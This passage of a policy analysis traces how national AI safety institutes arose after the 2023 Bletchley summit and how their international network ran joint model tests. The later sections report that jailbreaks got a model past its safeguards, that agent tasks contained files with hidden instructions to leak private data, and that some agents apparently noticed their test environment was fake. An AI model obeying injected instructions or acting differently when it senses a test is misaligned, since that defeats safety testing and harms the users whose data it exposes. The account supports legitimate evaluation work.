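The EU's place on the list is harder to settle, because its AI Office exists to enforce a law, the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Negotiators later added rules for general-purpose AI models, and the EU needed a body to apply them in all 27 member states. Parliament and the member governments reached a provisional deal in December 2023. The Commission signed the decision creating the office on 24 January 2024, before the Act was formally adopted, so that preparations could start early. The decision took effect on 21 February, and the Act came into force on 1 August.

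The European AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, and its head, Lucilla Sioli, has worked for the Commission since 1997. The Commission set up the office with €46.5 million from existing budgets. In 2024 the office had about 60 staff and planned to employ more than 140, including lawyers and policy experts as well as technical specialists.

The European AI Office's five units began work on 16 June 2024. Four cover AI research and robotics, regulation and compliance, innovation policy, and uses of AI for social good. The fifth, the AI Safety unit, most resembles an institute. The office evaluates general-purpose models for "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It also oversaw a voluntary code of practice on how companies can meet their obligations, including those on safety and security. Independent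 experts wrote the code, with comments from more than a thousand interested parties, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

The office differs most from the national institutes in its powers. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and it allowed the Commission to enforce them through the office starting a year later. A company that breaks them can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

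The Centre for Future Generations argued in 2024 that the EU AI Office is not an AI safety institute. It said the Commission had designed the office around the AI Act and gave it an institute's duties only later, when governments announced the international network of institutes in Seoul. The think tank also pointed to slow hiring. More than 104 days after its launch, the office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist. The British taskforce had published its first progress report after 81 days, and the American institute had hired Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, as its head of AI safety after 74 days.

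I would put less weight on the pace of hiring than on the order of events, because an institute that hires slowly is still an institute, and any comparison of speed depends on the start date one chooses. The order of events shows that the EU would have had an AI Office even if Britain had never opened an institute. Araujo and colleagues nevertheless included the office in their seven institutes, because evaluations were among its core activities, it had begun a technical dialogue with the American institute in July 2024, and it represented the EU at meetings of institutes.

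Both positions are reasonable because they concern different questions. The office belongs in a count of governments that can test advanced models, but not in a count of bodies that governments founded because of Britain's example. The role of safety institute may have spread to Brussels, where the Commission gave it to this existing office, and the relevant date for that is May 2024 rather than January.

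The EU is also hard to count because two of its member states, France and Germany, have institutes of their own. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Paris answers to the AI Office, regardless of the French institute's assessment of the model. The three rows in the table therefore represent three bodies with overlapping jurisdictions, and a study of countries should probably leave the EU out of its total and report it separately.

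### Italy

Italy signed the Seoul Statement in May 2024, as most of the adopters did, but did not become an adopter itself. The Centre for Future Generations left Italy out of its comparison that year, along with Australia, Canada, Germany and South Korea, because none of the five had announced much detail. Canada and South Korea opened institutes before the end of 2024, and Australia and Germany announced theirs later. Italy was not among the Network's founders in November 2024 and was still not a member in July 2026.

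All eleven signatories except Italy and Germany joined the Network. Kenya also joined, although it had not signed.

Italy has no institute under the function rule. Its AI law of September 2025 gave supervisory tasks to the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency, but checking whether companies follow the rules is different from finding out what a frontier model can do. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to name supervisory authorities of this kind. Only the AI Office represents Italy in the Network, whereas France is also a member in its own right.

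This makes Italy a useful comparison. It is a rich democracy that heard the same warnings as France and Germany and signed the same statement on the same day. Yet it has no institute, which suggests that the statement alone was not enough to produce one.

### One word for safety and security

English speakers usually distinguish safety (protection from accidents and unintended harm) from security (protection from deliberate attack). German *Sicherheit*, French *sécurité*, Dutch *veiligheid* and Chinese *anquan* can each mean either, so the English name of an institute in one of these languages depends partly on who translated it. In February 2025, Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name, and the English word began to look like evidence of whom a country was following. This made translation a serious problem for researchers classifying institutes.

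The French institute's name contains *sécurité*, and Britain's AI Security Institute calls it the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security in English. The Canadian government uses the same word in the official French name of what it calls a "Safety Institute" in English. France announced its institute on 31 January 2025, two weeks before Britain renamed its own, so France was not copying Britain's new emphasis on security.

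French has another word, *sûreté*, but it doesn't solve the problem because its meaning depends on the industry. In aviation it means protecting against attacks, while in nuclear power it means preventing accidents.

The German body had three English names within months. dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) used "safety". On the same day Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, called it a *Sicherheitsinstitut* in German and gave its English name as "AI Security Institute". Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) used both words in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*. They explain that the cybersecurity agency will cover "security" at first and the Federal Network Agency "safety", so the mandate includes both, whichever English name is used.

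Japanese and Korean names are easier to interpret. The Japanese name spells out the English words "safety institute" in Japanese script. The Korean name contains *anjeon*, which comes from the same Chinese characters as *anquan*, but Korean has a separate everyday word for security, *boan*, so "safety" is a sound translation. Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, an organisation with the word in its Chinese name may work on runaway AI, data protection or both, and readers can't tell which from its English name.

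Institutes should be classified by their mandates rather than their names. Work on loss of control and unreliable behaviour counts as safety, and work on cyberattacks and weapons as security. Most mandates include both, as the British one did when the institute still had "safety" in its name.

### A protocol for two coders

Two people who have never spoken to each other should be able to produce nearly the same list if they follow these steps:

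1. Take each national government as one case, and code the EU separately.
2. Find the first government page on which a head of government, minister or responsible agency commits to a named body. Ignore wishes, feasibility studies and proposals from outside government.
3. Read the mandate in its original language. Code the function as present only if the text assigns the body to test or evaluate advanced AI models, or if the body has published such tests under government authority.
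4. Find the earliest dated evidence of staff or technical work. If the government gave the job to an existing organisation, start from the day it did so.
5. Record every official name with the dates on which it applied. A new name never removes a country from the list.
6. Record Network membership and summit signatures in columns of their own, and never use them as proof that an institute exists.

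The coders would still disagree about some cases, and with so few countries each disagreement counts for a lot. Suppose both apply the function rule to the twelve jurisdictions in the table. They agree that nine pass and that Kenya doesn't, but one of them accepts Australia and India and the other rejects both. They agree on ten of twelve cases, or 83%, which sounds reassuring. However, nearly every case is a "yes", so they would often agree by luck. The first coder says yes to 11 of 12 and the second to 9 of 12, and the agreement to expect by chance is

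(11/12 × 9/12) + (1/12 × 3/12) = 102/144 ≈ 71%.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between coders, is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieve. Here it is (0.83 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.43 using unrounded figures. Researchers usually want a value well above that. The coders could raise it by adding countries that plainly have no institute, but this would not make it any clearer whether Australia or India counts as having one.

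Coders can also disagree even when they have the same documents. One may classify the EU AI Office as a regulator, while another counts it as a safety institute that also has a legal department. They may differ over whether a spokesperson's word is evidence that Germany's institute is operating. France had an AI Evaluation Center under its computer science and metrology institutes by July 2024, six months before it announced its present institute. Coders may choose different founding dates for France depending on whether they think the government created something new in 2025 or expanded existing work.

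## The American institute: follower or co-founder

The United States announced its AI safety institute on 1 November 2023. Britain had announced its own six days earlier but did not open it until 2 November. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) still referred to the British institute as "planned". This makes the United States the hardest case for the view that other governments copied Britain. Six days is very little time to copy an institution, but the two institutes had almost the same name, and the United States announced its institute at Britain's summit.

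### Before the summit

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which hosts the American institute, is the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards. In January 2023 it published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. ChatGPT was then two months old, and Britain did not announce its taskforce until April, so NIST's interest in AI risk was not a response to the taskforce and probably had little to do with ChatGPT.

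In June, Sunak visited Washington, and he and President Joe Biden issued a joint statement on economic cooperation, published by the White House as *The Atlantic Declaration* (2023). In it, the United States welcomed Sunak's plan for a summit on AI safety and promised to attend "at a high level". The two governments wanted the summit to explore ways to evaluate and monitor risks from AI. Both institutes later did similar work, but the statement's passage on AI does not mention an institute in either country. Sunak's proposals at the time were for international bodies. According to the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*, he planned to suggest a global AI watchdog similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency and a research body under CERN, the European physics laboratory.

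### Eight days in autumn 2023

On 26 October, Sunak announced "the world's first AI Safety Institute". He argued that Britain was well placed to create it because AI companies had given only the British government privileged access to their models. The same day, Vice President Kamala Harris's office announced that she would give a major speech on AI in London on 1 November and attend the summit on 2 November (Allen, 2023, *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen*). The White House had therefore planned her speech before it could react to Sunak's, though it may not yet have planned to announce an institute in it.

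On 30 October, Biden signed an executive order instructing federal agencies on AI. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* explained what the order required of four of the department's agencies. NIST would develop standards for building frontier models safely and create environments for testing them. Another agency would require developers to report how they tested their models and protected them from theft. The department said that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo would travel to the summit later that week, but it did not mention an institute.

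Two days later, the US government announced the institute in several statements. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, Raimondo (2023) welcomed the British institute, announced an American one inside NIST and promised a formal partnership between them. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, delivered at the American embassy in London, Harris (2023) said that she and Biden had "established" the institute. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) used the future tense, which was more accurate because the institute did not yet have a director.

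Britain opened its institute on 2 November, and its government listed a partnership with the American institute as already agreed. The same day, NIST (2023) invited companies, universities and others to join a consortium attached to the American institute. It gave them a month to apply and scheduled a workshop for 17 November.

### Did the United States copy Britain?

Some observers at the time, including Stickings (2023) in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*, described the American plan as an imitation of Britain's. Later writers mostly agree that the idea was British. Araujo and colleagues note that people typically credit Britain with conceiving the model, and Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the institutes as one of Britain's main contributions to the field. But the fact that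 Britain had the idea first does not show that the United States copied it.

The Americans probably started work before Sunak's speech. By 2 November NIST had worked out what consortium members would contribute, what kind of legal agreement they would sign and how they should apply, and government lawyers rarely work that fast. However, NIST might have prepared the consortium to carry out the executive order and attached it to an institute at the last minute. In that case, the Americans could have copied the institute's name in the six days after the speech, even though the work had begun earlier.

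Slower copying is more plausible. American officials could have admired Britain's taskforce and spent the summer planning their own version. A memo from those months proposing an American body because Britain had one would confirm this. So would drafts of the announcement showing that a NIST testing programme became an "AI Safety Institute" after 26 October.

The American design differed from the British one in ways that make close copying less likely. The White House wanted its institute to test models for dangerous capabilities and also to produce guidance for regulators on watermarking, privacy and algorithmic discrimination. Harris argued against a narrow idea of AI safety in her speech. A White House official explained in a briefing that she often asked "existential to whom?", because bias or disinformation can feel like an existential threat to the people it harms (Bilbassy-Charters,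 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*). The contrast was partly rhetorical, since Sunak had also promised that the British institute would look at bias and misinformation. Even so, the White House would probably not have sent Harris to London to correct the British emphasis if it had wanted to be seen following Britain.

### Did the two governments plan it together?

The best evidence for coordination is in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). An unnamed British official said that the United States had told Britain "months ago" that it planned to open an institute, and that the two sides had intended the announcement to coincide with the summit. An American official added that the administration had worked very closely with Britain on the summit and the policy announcements. Coordination would explain why the Commerce Department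 did not mention the institute on 30 October and why Britain could list a partnership with it three days later.

However, both officials had a reason to exaggerate how carefully the two governments had planned together, because journalists were asking whether the Americans had upstaged Sunak and joint planning was the obvious way to deny it. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the United States "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing insensitive. The White House partly supported his view in its briefing, where it presented American policy as a model for the world and promised to reassert American leadership on AI.

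Two governments can coordinate and still be rivals, for example by agreeing on a date and then competing for attention on the day. A harder problem is that the Americans may have decided alone and merely told Britain, in which case the two governments coordinated only the timing.

The British official's account also suggests that the Americans may have influenced the British. If the Americans described their plans months before the summit, British ministers may have known about them when they decided to make their temporary taskforce a permanent institute. In that case, Sunak's claim to the world's first institute depended on announcing it a few days before the Americans announced theirs. Minutes of British and American meetings between June and October 2023 could show who proposed what. Testimony from someone like Raimondo or Hogarth would also help, especially if it showed that one government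 changed its plans because of a promise by the other.

### Would the United States have acted anyway?

The case that the American institute was an independent response rests on the executive order. According to NIST, the order required it to write a companion to its risk framework for generative AI, produce guidance on authenticating and watermarking content, develop benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, and build test environments. The last two tasks are much of what a safety institute does. Once Biden signed the order, NIST had to do this work, whatever the responsible unit was called.

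One objection is that the order may have been a product of the summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued soon afterwards that the summit had spurred other jurisdictions towards faster and potentially more comprehensive action, and gave the order as an example. The summit may well have served as a deadline, because Biden's officials would not have wanted to arrive in Britain with nothing to show. But a two-day meeting abroad is unlikely to explain the whole order, which built on commitments that the White House had obtained from leading AI companies earlier that year and gave work to agencies responsible for patents, export controls and telecommunications.

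Confirming this reading would require a White House or NIST plan for a separate testing body, written before any discussion of the subject with Britain and ideally before April 2023. Early drafts of the order would be the place to look. The January 2023 framework is not enough, because it shows that NIST was interested in AI risk but not that anyone wanted an institute.

Each of the three readings explains a different part of the decision. The United States would very probably have had a government programme for testing advanced AI without Britain, because the order required one. The summit, and probably an understanding between the two governments, determined when and where the United States announced the institute. British influence is most likely in the choice to present the programme as an "AI Safety Institute", though the two sides may have settled on the name together. "Co-founder"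 is therefore a better description than "follower". The next governments to act may not have been co-founders, since British officials intended to spend the second day of the summit persuading others to set up their own institutes, according to Sifted's *The UK and US are setting up national AI safety institutes* (2023).

### A testing body inside a standards agency

The administration put the institute in NIST partly because the order had already given NIST the work. NIST also had the risk framework, staff skilled in measurement and long experience of writing standards with industry. As an existing agency, it could start on a president's instruction, without waiting for Congress to create a new agency, but a later president could change the institute just as easily.

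Being part of NIST gave the American institute a role in standards that the British one lacked. When British testers developed a better way to measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack, they could publish it and hope others would use it. The American institute could turn a similar method into official guidance from an agency whose definitions and metrics companies already used. Such guidance is voluntary, but a regulator can refer to it in a rule, and a customer can require a supplier to follow it in a contract. The White House expected regulators to use the institute's guidance this way, so the institute could affect regulation even though it had no regulatory powers.

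The first appointments reflected this mixture of politics and measurement. In February 2024, the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House adviser who had worked on the executive order, as director, and Elham Tabassi, who coordinated federal AI standards at NIST, as chief technology officer. The department still wrote that the institute "will be established", although Harris had called it established three months earlier.

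The consortium was the most distinctive part of the American design. Members had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and outside organisations pool resources for research. NIST asked them to contribute resources such as expertise, models, data, computing infrastructure, or space for visiting researchers and workshops. The expertise it wanted ranged from the science of measuring AI to economics and the study of how people work with machines. Members would join shared projects, try prototype tests and discuss what good practice should be.

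When Raimondo launched the consortium in February 2024, it had more than 200 members, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. By the order's first anniversary, the department counted about 280. Members included AI companies, universities and civil society groups. The consortium gave a small institute access to far more expertise than it could have hired, and companies are more likely to follow guidance they help write. But it also meant that companies were helping to design the tests for their own products, which is awkward for a body meant to scrutinize them independently. Britain had tried to solve the same shortage of expertise mainly by recruiting researchers into government.

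In May 2024, as the next AI summit opened in Seoul, Raimondo published a strategic vision for the institute. The US Department of Commerce announced at the same time that the institute had established a presence in the San Francisco area, near the leading AI companies, and that the United States would host a meeting of similar institutes there. Over the institute's first year, the department also released guidance and software intended to make AI systems safer and more trustworthy. By then the United States was helping to spread the model, however much it had borrowed from Britain.

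### The agreement of April 2024

Raimondo and Donelan signed the promised partnership, a memorandum of understanding, in Washington on 1 April 2024, five months after the summit. Governments generally use such memorandums to record their intentions without creating enforceable obligations, which makes them quicker to conclude than treaties and easier to abandon.

The commitments were modest. The two institutes would work together on research, evaluations and guidance, FedScoop's *Department of Commerce announces US, UK AI safety partnership* reported. They also planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and were considering staff exchanges, according to the Claims Journal's *US, Britain Announce Formal Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2024). ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported that the partnership took effect immediately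 and that both governments committed to seeking similar agreements with other countries.

At the signing, Raimondo called the memorandum the culmination of the commitment she had made at Bletchley Park (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). She expected further partnerships to create a global network of safety institutes and possibly other government-backed scientific organisations. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the summit led the two institutes to cooperate, but not that it created the American one, because Raimondo announced the institute in the same speech in which she promised to cooperate.

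### The joint tests

After testing a model that was already public, the institutes soon began testing unreleased ones. In August 2024 the American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. That autumn the American and British institutes tested one unreleased model from each company.

The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released in October. The two institutes ran separate but complementary tests in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They compared it with its predecessor and with OpenAI models of the time. On cyber tasks it performed about as well as the best of them. The American testers also tried publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions,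 and in most cases the model gave answers that its built-in safeguards should have prevented.

The second model was OpenAI's o1, which the institutes tested before its release in December. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. In the American tests, o1 performed much like the comparison models, except that it solved some hacking problems involving cryptography that none of the others had solved. For both models, the institutes warned that their time and resources had been limited and that their findings were preliminary.

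Both models fell behind the frontier long ago, so their scores are no guide to what AI can do today. The institutes published their findings on Claude in November 2024 and on o1 in December, after Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea had already committed to creating institutes. Only governments that decided later, such as those of Australia and Germany, could have taken the published findings into account.

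## Whether the summits produced the institutes

British officials meant to use the second day at Bletchley Park to persuade other governments to set up institutes, but they secured a looser promise. On 2 November 2023 the leaders of ten countries and the EU met executives from leading AI companies. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of that session, states that governments "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest in public sector capability for testing". They also planned to explore staff exchanges, work towards shared testing methods and, when it was safe, pass their results to countries where companies would release the models.

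A government could have kept this promise by funding a university laboratory or, given the phrase about circumstances, by doing nothing. Still, the countries that made it were much more likely to announce an institute later. Eight of the ten had not announced one when they made the promise, and all of those except Italy have done so since. Among the other 18 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, only India clearly has. This is weaker evidence for coordination than it looks, because Britain had picked rich partners, namely the rest of the G7 plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Such countries might well have copied Britain, or become worried about AI on their own, without promising anything.

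### Four summits

Bletchley became the first of a series, and most of the summits had institutes announced around them.

| Summit | Dates | Host | Institutes announced within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | United Kingdom, United States |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Singapore, South Korea |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | India, France |
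| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | None |

The link is most visible in Seoul, where South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said on 22 May that his country would open an institute that year and join an international network. India and France announced their institutes on consecutive days, less than two weeks before the Paris summit they co-chaired.

The Paris and New Delhi meetings were called the AI Action Summit and the AI Impact Summit, as the organisers had dropped "safety" from the title. No government announced an institute around the New Delhi meeting, and the two most recent adopters, Australia and Germany, both acted months away from any summit. Japan, the EU and Canada had also made their announcements in the long gap between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. If the summits did encourage governments to found institutes, the effect seems to have weakened after Paris.

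### The Seoul Statement

Writers most often cite a document from the Seoul summit as the origin of the spread. In that document, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same ten countries and the EU "commend" the work of creating or expanding public AI safety institutions, including safety institutes, and declare a shared intent to make their technical methods compatible. The statement lists steps that "may" follow, such as sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, building evaluations together and setting up common technical resources. It ends with a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners".

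The statement does not oblige a signatory to have an institute. It also does not specify who would belong to the network, when it would start, who would pay for it, how it would make decisions, or what governments should do if one of them finds that a model is dangerous. The Seoul Declaration, to which leaders attached the statement, is looser still. In the text that the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders support institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". Italy could meet that description with the agencies that supervise its AI law. A UK government press release made the agreement sound firmer, announcing that it had "committed nations to work together to launch an international network".

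The statement also came too late to explain several of the institutes. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, listed Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore as having set up institutes between the two summits, along with the EU's AI Office. Six weeks before the Seoul summit, Canada had promised money for an institute. Of the other five signatories, South Korea announced its institute during the summit, and four had announced nothing by then. France followed after eight months, Australia after eighteen and Germany after more than two years, while Italy never did. Because the statement set no deadline, it is harder to credit it with an institute the longer the signatory took.

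### A test of the dates

One way to check whether the announcements really cluster around summits is to ask how often so many would fall there by luck. Suppose that the summits made no difference and that each follower was equally likely to announce its institute on any day. Let *p* be the share of days that lie within 14 days of a summit, *n* the number of followers and *k* the number that announced inside one of these windows. The probability of *k* or more is then

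P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* followers out of *n*.

Nobody could follow Britain before Sunak's speech of 26 October 2023, so the period starts the next day. It ends on 9 June 2026, when Germany announced the most recent institute, and lasts 957 days. The four windows cover 21, 30, 30 and 33 of those days, a total of 114, so *p* is 114/957, or about 0.119. The first window is short because part of it falls before the speech.

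Ten followers, all but Kenya, have an announcement date. By chance alone, about one of these dates would fall inside a window, but five do: those of the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and France. The probability of five or more doing so by chance is roughly 1 in 280.

The result is weaker without South Korea, France and India, which each hosted or co-chaired a summit. Two of the remaining seven followers made their announcements inside the summit windows, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Widening the windows to 30 days weakens the result further, because they then cover 226 days, nearly a quarter of the period, but include no additional announcements. The closest announcement outside them is Canada's, which came 44 days before the Seoul summit.

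| | Inside a window | Probability, 14-day windows | Probability, 30-day windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All followers | 5 of 10 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| Without hosts and co-chairs | 2 of 7 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Two of the dates are less exact than the calculation implies, because the table of institutes gives only the month. Singapore's is May 2024, and the Seoul window covers all of that month except the first six days. Japan's is December 2023, which is outside even the wider Bletchley window unless the announcement came on the 1st or 2nd.

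The end date matters less. Ending the period on 5 December 2026 lowers *p* to 0.10 and the probability for all ten followers to about 0.002.

More seriously, the formula treats the announcements as independent. India and France acted a day apart, and Singapore and South Korea in the same month. Counting each pair as a single event leaves three of eight inside the 14-day windows, with a probability of about 0.06. This probably overcorrects, because pairs are to be expected if summits do cause announcements, but it shows how much the result depends on a few governments. The American case also shows this. The United States was closer to a co-founder than a follower, and without it and the hosts, Singapore is the only country left inside a window.

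### What the dates leave open

Even if announcements of new institutes clearly clustered around the summits, that could mean only that ministers like to have something to announce there. The US Department of Commerce, for example, wrote that its announcement of the US institute "coincides with" Raimondo's visit to Bletchley, but the institute's work came from Biden's executive order.

Hosts have further reasons to found institutes. A government that invites the world to discuss AI safety looks odd without a body that works on it, and its officials have already spent a year on the subject. It can also get money from its finance ministry more easily when foreign leaders are about to visit. The result that excludes hosts is therefore no better a test of whether summits produced institutes, because if South Korea founded an institute because it was about to hold a summit, then the summit did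 produce one. Excluding hosts tests the narrower idea that attending a summit was enough, and the dates give little support to that.

Narrow windows can also miss real effects, because a promise made at one summit may take months to be funded. Singapore is a possible example. In the UK government's launch announcement of November 2023, Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, agreed with "the principle that governments should develop capabilities to test" frontier models and said that Singapore's media and technology regulator would work with the British institute to build those capabilities. Singapore had therefore been committed to such work for half a year by the time of the Seoul summit. Its decision counts towards Seoul in the test, but may have had more to do with Bletchley.

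The test leaves out a smaller cluster in the dates on which institutes were formally created. Canada created its institute on 12 November 2024 and South Korea on 27 November, and the new network of institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. Both governments had already promised an institute, so the meeting cannot explain their decisions, but it may have led them to act sooner. Neither would have wanted to send delegates from an institute it had only promised, although the end of the year is also a common deadline and could explain the timing.

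### The Network's launch

The San Francisco meeting turned the "shared ambition" of Seoul into the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to NIST's fact sheet (2024), the American institute was the Network's first chair. The ten members were Kenya and all the Seoul signatories except Germany and Italy, which took part only through the EU.

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described the network as a forum for technical experts and set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. It qualified each one with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members can decide for themselves whether to run joint tests, for example, or share results from their own evaluations.

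Members and outside funders also committed more than $11 million to research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images of child abuse and voices cloned for fraud. NIST's figures add up to that total if you count only one year of the Australian and South Korean money. South Korea's full commitment was $7.2 million over four years. The United States put in $3.8 million for building AI capacity in poorer countries more generally, through USAID, the aid agency that the next administration shut down in 2025.

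Members also agreed on six qualities that risk assessments of advanced AI should have. One was that others could reproduce them, which the Network's first test had just shown to be hard.

### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same three public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the tests, especially two of them, as probably too easy to tell good models apart. The institutes used them anyway because they wanted to compare their testing procedures.

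On primary-school mathematics problems, the Americans scored the model at 96.4%, the British at 94.8% and the Singaporeans at 89.9%. The teams exchanged code and records and traced the differences to the limits they had set on the length of the model's answers and the way their software picked the final answer out of the text. After they fixed this, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

A reading test that included unanswerable questions produced a wider gap, with scores from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States. The gap arose because the Americans had written more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, not because anyone had made a mistake. If governments had agreed to take precautions with any model that scored above 80, only the United States would have had to act.

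The next exercise tested models in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which members presented in Paris that February. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covers two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. With help from the other institutes, the organisers translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were harmless, some were meant to draw out help with crimes, breaches of privacy or theft of intellectual property, and others were jailbreaks. Another model graded the responses, and people who knew each language then checked its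 grades.

The human checkers found 85% of one model's responses acceptable and 74% of the other's. Safeguards were slightly weaker in most languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. English did worse than other languages on privacy, which surprised the testers.

The more useful finding was that the automated grader disagreed with the human checkers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and almost 19% of the time in Japanese. In these disagreements, a model had often opened with a warning and then helped anyway. When asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be sent for a DNA test, one model explained what the sample would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted the response because of the warning, but the human checker rejected it because the detail amounted to encouragement.

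Local knowledge also mattered. Canadian staff, who handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada because the copyright expired there in 2016. Vij and colleagues warn that the results come from one run per language and, in most languages, few checkers.

For the third exercise, in 2025, the institutes turned to agents, AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. Britain led a strand on cybersecurity, and Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the Singaporean strand gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that nothing harmful could happen. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but contained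 a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

The better model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%, far below the rates in the earlier exercise. These figures partly reflect a lack of skill, because a model could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use the tools. In English, execution failed in about 30% of the harmless tasks. Automated graders did even worse than before. The two that the institutes tried disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language. In a few cases an agent seemed to detect that its environment was fake, which makes its behaviour a poor guide to what it would do in real use.

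The institutes learned more about testing than about the models from all three exercises. For a government deciding whether to found an institute, the exercises showed that the work was difficult and that a country's own languages needed attention, but they gave no evidence that an institute had prevented any harm.

### From joint tests to common guidance

When members renamed the Network in San Diego in December 2025, they also made Britain its coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which members agreed. For example, evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, and should publish enough detail for others to repeat the test. Five questions remained open, including how much to publish when a method could help people misuse a model. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes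 wrote papers on three of these questions for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

At the time of the Seoul meeting, the Network also completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build, and covers automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's responses. An evaluator should first define the ability it wants to measure and check that an existing test measures it. The evaluator must then choose between giving every model identical instructions and adapting them to bring out each model's best performance, a choice that had divided the institutes in the pilot. The guidance also recommends comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample, which the later exercises had shown to be necessary.

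The Network's guidance is narrow in scope. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although shared approaches to interpreting tests were one of the aims in the 2024 mission statement. The omission of agents is large because companies were by then deploying their most capable models as agents, though 20 months is a short time for ten governments to agree on technical matters. According to the AI Security Institute, members will give particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

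### Doubts about the Network

Some observers doubted from the start that the Network would survive political change. Donald Trump had won the American election two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, and TIME reported that nobody knew what this would mean for the American institute. Hersey (2024) raised the same worry about both leading members in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*. The United States has stayed in the Network, though less prominently. According to the Australian government, it attended a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, but it took no part in the agent exercise whose findings members published there. It hosted the San Diego meeting that December. Two months later NIST wrote that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions.

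A second group of doubts concerned the Network's lack of structure. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, observed that it had no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions and was better thought of as a gathering than as an organisation. They proposed a secretariat and tiers of membership, with full voting rights only for countries that had an established institute. *Safer together*, an article based partly on a report by the nonprofit The Future Society, compared three kinds of secretariat. One that rotated between countries would share influence but lose accumulated knowledge. A permanent one in a single country would be steadier but might look biased, and one inside the UN or the OECD would have more legitimacy but move slowly. Members have adopted only a light version of a secretariat, with the United States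 as first chair and then Britain as coordinator. The informality has an advantage, since it left an American administration suspicious of international bodies with little to withdraw from.

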